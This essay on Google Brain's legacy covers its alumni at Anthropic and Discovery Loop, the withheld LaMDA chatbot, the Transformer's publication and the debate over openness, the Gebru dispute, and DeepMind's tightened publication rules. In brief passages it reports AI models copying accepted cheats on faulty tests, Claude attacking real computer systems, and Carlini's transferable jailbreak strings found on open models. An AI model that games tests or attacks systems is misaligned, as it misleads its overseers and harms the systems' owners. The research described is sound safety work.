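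Other moves mainly serve capabilities. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer, joined OpenAI in June 2026. In August, Jeff Dean and Quoc Le founded Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Dean's longtime programming partner, and Oriol Vinyals, who had moved from Brain to DeepMind. The company aims to automate machine learning research. This could also help safety research, but capabilities would probably benefit first, because a computer can measure a model's speed or accuracy far more easily than its safety.

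### Did the alumni make AI safer?

Critics say Anthropic's founders sped up the race they now warn about. Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao reports that he wanted a language model good enough for people to give it meaningful feedback about human values. Some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually, but he argued for using all 10,000 chips of a new supercomputer at once. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion weights, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. His group also published "scaling laws", formulas for how performance improves with more compute, data and weights, which gave rivals a reason to spend more. By Hao's account, GPT-3 led DeepMind to put more resources into language models and Dean to urge Google to pool its compute.

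The charge is largely right, but the size of the effect is guesswork. Some critics think OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. But Google had released a language model with 11 billion weights in 2019, and Microsoft announced one with 17 billion in early 2020, so others were already scaling up, though less boldly. OpenAI might also have built GPT-3 without Amodei, because Sutskever wanted to scale up too, but then much of the responsibility would shift to Sutskever, who was also a Brain alumnus.

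Anthropic's defenders reply that safety needs laboratories at the frontier, because some failures appear only in the most capable models and outsiders usually can't inspect those models' internal activity. They also argue that if cautious people refuse to build such models, less cautious people will. Lindsey's team does use its access to investigate misbehaviour, but some of the cases are attacks that Claude itself made on real computer systems.

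It is unclear whether Anthropic's models behave better than its rivals'. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat that had been accepted and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, whereas every OpenAI model in the experiments cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites a 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

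A frontier laboratory can also choose to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and the delay does not apply to other laboratories. If the founders' earlier work had brought dangerous systems forward by one year, more than a hundred such delays would be needed to offset it. The estimate leaves out what Anthropic learns in those six weeks and the effect of any rival following its example, but these benefits would have to be very large to make up the difference.

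Brain deserves only a small share of the credit or blame for Anthropic as a company. Amodei left Brain more than four years before Anthropic existed, and the dispute that led to its founding took place at OpenAI. He would probably have joined OpenAI even without Brain, since OpenAI was hiring people with his interests. Brain deserves more credit for Anthropic's interpretability research. Olah had no university degree, and few other laboratories would have given him a research post and years to study what artificial neurons do. Brain did not launch Sutskever's career, since he had helped build the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest before Google hired him.

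Brain contributed much more to Discovery Loop. Dean and Le worked at Brain for most of its existence. In 2016, Le and his Brain colleague Barret Zoph trained one neural network to design others, an early attempt at what Discovery Loop now wants to do.

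## Whether Brain's openness helped or harmed safety

Brain published most of what it discovered, through research papers, code and trained models, and anyone could use the results, including laboratories that became Google's rivals. The effect of such openness on safety depends heavily on what a laboratory publishes, because a better way to build models and knowledge of a flaw in an existing model are useful to different people.

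### What Brain published and what Google kept

Dean encouraged his researchers to publish as much as they could. Brain also gave away TensorFlow, the code for the Transformer and, in 2019, the trained weights of a large language model called T5. It did this partly out of generosity and partly to attract researchers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom noted in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that talented researchers want to build a reputation, so they prefer employers that let them publish.

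Google was far more careful with chatbots. Around 2018, Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, started one called Meena as a side project. The team trained it on 40 billion words of public social-media conversation and described it in a 2020 paper. According to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, the team wanted to release Meena, at least in the limited way OpenAI had released its language model GPT-2. Google's leaders refused, saying Meena did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness.

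Shazeer then joined the project, and the team gave the chatbot more data and compute and renamed it LaMDA. He and De Freitas tried to get it into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month, and later asked for a public demo. Google experimented with LaMDA in Assistant but never approved the demo. Pichai personally asked the two men to stay but did not promise a release. They left in late 2021 and founded Character, whose chatbots play famous or invented characters. The public could not try LaMDA until August 2022, when Google offered a limited version through its AI Test Kitchen app, according to a news report reposted by Kowatek.

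Google said it held back out of caution about harm. In November 2022, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research, told the Associated Press that letting people mass-produce text and images without controls would not be responsible (O'Brien, 2023, *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*). OpenAI released ChatGPT four weeks later. Google's staff also remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had goaded into praising Hitler in 2016.

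Current and former employees gave Fox Business a second explanation, fear for Google's reputation and search advertising. Search ads brought in most of Alphabet's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022, and a chatbot that invents answers does more damage to a search company than to a start-up.

Both motives were probably real, and they led to the same decision while Google was ahead. They began to conflict after ChatGPT was released. About ten weeks later, Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, and said it wanted testers to have it even if it wasn't perfect. Tools built on LaMDA were still recommending restaurants that did not exist. Google had improved the model's safety over the years, but the sudden change suggests that the company's caution depended on having no serious competitor.

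Google's caution about LaMDA was still reasonable. In 2024 a Florida mother sued Character and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of Character's chatbots, killed himself. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle. But keeping LaMDA inside Google did not stop the technology from reaching the public, because the people who knew how to build it could leave.

### How openness could make AI more dangerous

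Google withheld its chatbots from the public but published papers on how they worked. Publication helps people who can use a discovery but could not have made it alone. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) calls this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Finished code helps people with modest skills, and trained weights help people who can't afford to train a model. A new scientific idea helps highly skilled groups that narrowly missed it, so Brain's papers helped other leading laboratories most.

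OpenAI was in that position. Sutskever recalled in 2023 that, the day after the Transformer paper came out, it was clear to him and his colleagues that the design overcame the limits of older networks. OpenAI published its first GPT model, a Transformer, a year later.

Bostrom worried mainly that openness makes the race to build advanced AI closer. If every laboratory has the same methods, only compute and data separate them. If a powerful system needs six months of safety work after it is otherwise finished, a laboratory with a year's lead can do that work and still be first, but one with a two-month lead has to choose between safety and staying ahead. The same applies to any safety measure that makes a system slower or less capable. Bostrom thought this mattered more than any general speeding-up of AI, which he expected to be modest.

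In January 2023 The Washington Post reported, from interviews with six current and former employees of Google and Meta, that ChatGPT's success had created pressure at Google to move faster, possibly at the expense of safety. ChatGPT was a Transformer, so Google was hurrying to catch up with a product built on its own published research. Publishing that research made it possible for OpenAI to release ChatGPT, but the pressure came from OpenAI's decision to do so.

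A laboratory also can't take back a published method. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2 because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. Because the design was already public, two master's students at Brown University were able to build and release their own version within months, partly to prove that withholding it was futile.

### How openness could make AI safer

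The usual argument for openness comes from computer security. When researchers publish a flaw in a program, its makers can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every user. Attackers may well have found the flaw anyway, so publication mostly helps defenders.

AI fits this pattern only in part. Shevlane and Dafoe gave the example of criminals who used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's trust in a familiar voice, a weakness that nobody can patch quickly. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases. They left out the other benefits of publication, such as economic growth, and discussed accidents only in an appendix.

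Research on a model's own flaws is closer to computer security, because the model's developers can retrain it or add filters. In 2020 Carlini, then at Brain, and colleagues at several institutions got GPT-2 to reproduce more than 600 passages from its training data, including names and contact details. OpenAI had already released the weights, so the team could generate as much text as it needed and measure the probability the model assigned to each passage. Developers learned from this that language models can leak private data, and could start removing repeated passages from the data before training.

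Open models help attackers in the same way. In 2023 a group that included Carlini used small open models to find strings of characters that made the models answer harmful requests. Many of the strings also worked on ChatGPT and Bard, whose weights were secret. Developers could block those strings, but the method for finding new ones was public too.

Bostrom gave two reasons why outsiders might help safety more than capabilities. Developers can fool themselves about a system's safety more easily than about its abilities, which they can test, so outsiders can correct more errors about safety. Outsiders are also more likely to work on problems whose solution benefits everyone. Both reasons are plausible, though thousands of outsiders have also used open research to make models more capable.

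Openness can also keep a single company from controlling advanced AI. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, described the fear of such control as common and justified, and noted that safety researchers disagreed about how open the field should be. But publishing a method does not spread power very widely when using it takes enormous compute. Brain's papers helped create a handful of rich competitors, which reduces the risk of one company holding too much power but increases the risk of a race.

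### Applying both arguments to the Transformer

The Transformer is the hardest case, because it mattered most and nobody saw the danger when Brain published it. The 2017 paper was about translation, and OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 came twenty months later, so even a careful safety review would almost certainly have approved publication.

Comparing the benefits to attackers and defenders does little to show whether Brain should have published the 2017 Transformer paper. A criminal could not have done much harm with the paper alone, and defenders had no attack to prepare for. Both attackers and defenders benefited later. In 2019 a team at the University of Washington built Grover, a Transformer that wrote fake news articles. Grover was also the best detector of its own articles, distinguishing them from real ones with 92% accuracy, against 73% for the best other detectors. But when the team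 filtered out the articles that Grover caught, the rest were harder to detect.

The effect on the race matters more, and it depends on how long Google could have kept the secret. If another laboratory would have found something as good within one to two years, secrecy would have given Google a lead of at most that long. The lead would probably have been shorter, since researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs, and all eight of the paper's authors eventually left Google.

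Shevlane and Dafoe would object to this reasoning. If two laboratories each publish a dangerous method because the other would soon do so anyway, each has a good excuse, but together they have spread the method. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore advise researchers to ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. That is the right question for someone deciding on a policy, but an estimate of how much one paper changed history still has to consider what rivals would have done.

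Bostrom's argument that early openness does less harm than late openness also favours Brain. He reasoned that old discoveries will have spread anyway by the time AI becomes dangerous, and a method from 2017 would surely have been common knowledge by 2026. But publication also gave OpenAI several years to raise money, hire researchers and attract users, and those advantages would remain after everyone had the method. Publishing the Transformer was therefore a sensible decision in 2017, but it probably made the later race closer.

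Secrecy would not necessarily have been safer. Google might have used its lead to work on safety, as its caution over LaMDA suggests, or to build products. Outside researchers would have had much less time to study Transformers before companies released them to millions of people. But openness also let laboratories share a design, and with it, possibly, the same flaws. Bostrom had warned of this, and attacks developed on small open models that also worked on ChatGPT are an example.

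### The dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper

Brain's openness had limits before the race began. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, which studied bias and other social harms. The team reported to Samy Bengio, a research manager at Brain, but its work was separate from Brain's research on building models.

In 2020 Gebru, Mitchell, the linguist Emily Bender and others wrote a paper on the risks of large language models. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* argued that training such models uses a lot of energy, that people mistake fluent writing for understanding, and that text from the web overrepresents some groups. GPT-2's training data, for example, came from pages linked on Reddit, and about two thirds of Reddit's American users were men.

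Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She asked who had objected and why, and said that if Google didn't tell her, she would agree on a date to leave. She also complained in an email to a Brain mailing list for women and their allies. Google then ended her employment at once. Gebru says Google fired her for refusing to retract the paper and for the email, while Google says it accepted her resignation. Dean told staff that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before the deadline and had ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased.

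Late submission and missing references are ordinary problems that authors can usually fix by revising. This paper already cited more than a hundred works, and a computer science conference accepted it and published it in March 2021. Google's objections may have been sincere, but they do not explain why it demanded a withdrawal instead of changes. Reuters also reported in December 2020 that Google had introduced a special review for sensitive topics and had asked researchers on at least three papers not to portray its technology negatively.

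The public could still read the paper, and the dispute made it famous. The dispute probably did lasting damage to the team and to other employees' willingness to write critical papers. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company, and Bengio resigned that April. In May, Google promised to double its AI ethics group.

### The retreat from openness

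In February 2023, two months before the merger, Dean told his researchers to stop sharing new work until Google had turned it into products. His reason was that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. Dean's researchers had published nearly 500 studies since 2019, according to the Washington Post's account, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*.

OpenAI was also becoming less open. In Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, Sutskever called it "wrong" to have shared research so widely and predicted that everyone would soon see that open-sourcing AI is unwise. He argued this on safety grounds, but said in the same 2023 interview that competition was the more pressing reason to share less at the time.

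Google DeepMind tightened the publication rules further after the merger. According to a report quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Seven current and former scientists described the tougher vetting. One said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

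The reports also describe resistance to papers that made Google look bad. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* mentions unpublished work on weaknesses in Google's and OpenAI's models. A person close to DeepMind told the Financial Times, which broke the story, that the company did not block papers on security flaws but gave the affected firms time to fix the flaws before publication. According to Joshua Berkowitz's blog, DeepMind said that early decisions spared researchers wasted effort and that it still published hundreds of papers a year.

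Carlini's departure supports the researchers' account. He had joined Brain in 2018 because it was the best place to do open research. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder, and that he had published only by forcing his way through "regardless of what the rules say". He blamed DeepMind's leaders, not his colleagues or direct managers. He believes that research on flaws in AI should be open by default because no single organization can find and fix them all.

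Carlini chose Anthropic because, as he understood it, the company kept its methods for building models secret but published its safety research. He admitted that he had received special assurances that others might not get. His account is one side of an internal disagreement, and he chose not to give details, but it matches what the other scientists described.

These rules mainly serve competition. A policy designed for safety would withhold methods that make models more capable and publish flaws soon after developers had had time to respond. Bostrom considered openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", as long as it did not reveal too much else. Google's reported rules delayed capabilities research but also made some research on flaws harder to publish. Waiting to publish a method until it is in a product also means outsiders can't warn about a problem until the public is already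 exposed to it.

A rule adopted for commercial reasons can still help safety. If rivals get a method six months later, Google has more room to slow down, but only if it is ahead and willing to use the time. It was not ahead in August 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Google's best released model ranked behind those of several American and Chinese competitors, and that one engineer had been working 60-hour weeks to catch up.

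Nobody has measured how much safety research the restrictions prevented, since unpublished papers usually leave no public trace. Google also remained partly open. It has released the weights of a family of smaller models called Gemma, and in 2024 DeepMind published hundreds of sparse autoencoders for studying them. Academics who can't afford to train such tools can use them for free. But outsiders can't learn everything that might go wrong in the largest models by studying small open ones.

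### Speaking about the risks

Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who had joined Google with Sutskever, resigned in May 2023. He told The New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." The excuse is partly sound, because many groups were working on neural networks by then, but almost anyone in a crowded field could use it.

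Hinton did not blame Google. He said that until the previous year it had been a "proper steward" of the technology, careful not to release anything that might cause harm, and that competition with Microsoft had changed this. When the article seemed to imply that he had left to criticize Google, he replied that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company, and that Google "has acted very responsibly". This is strong evidence that Google's caution before ChatGPT was partly sincere, since he had no job left to protect. It is weaker evidence of how Google treated critical research, which Hinton was not discussing.

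Less famous employees have found it harder to speak out. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a protest at DeepMind's London office against contracts that forbid staff to disparage the company. Dozens of employees joined an internal discussion about the clause, and some compared it to Orwell's *1984*. Google replied that it does not apply the restriction to former employees and has changed the contracts for new ones, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind: contracts ban criticism for life* (2026). Existing staff want their contracts changed too.

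Some researchers have spoken out despite the clause. In 2026 Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, publicly called the limits in Google's contract with the Pentagon "meaningless weasel words". Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on DeepMind's safety team, tried to win Dean's support inside the company before resigning over the same contract in June and publicly explaining why.
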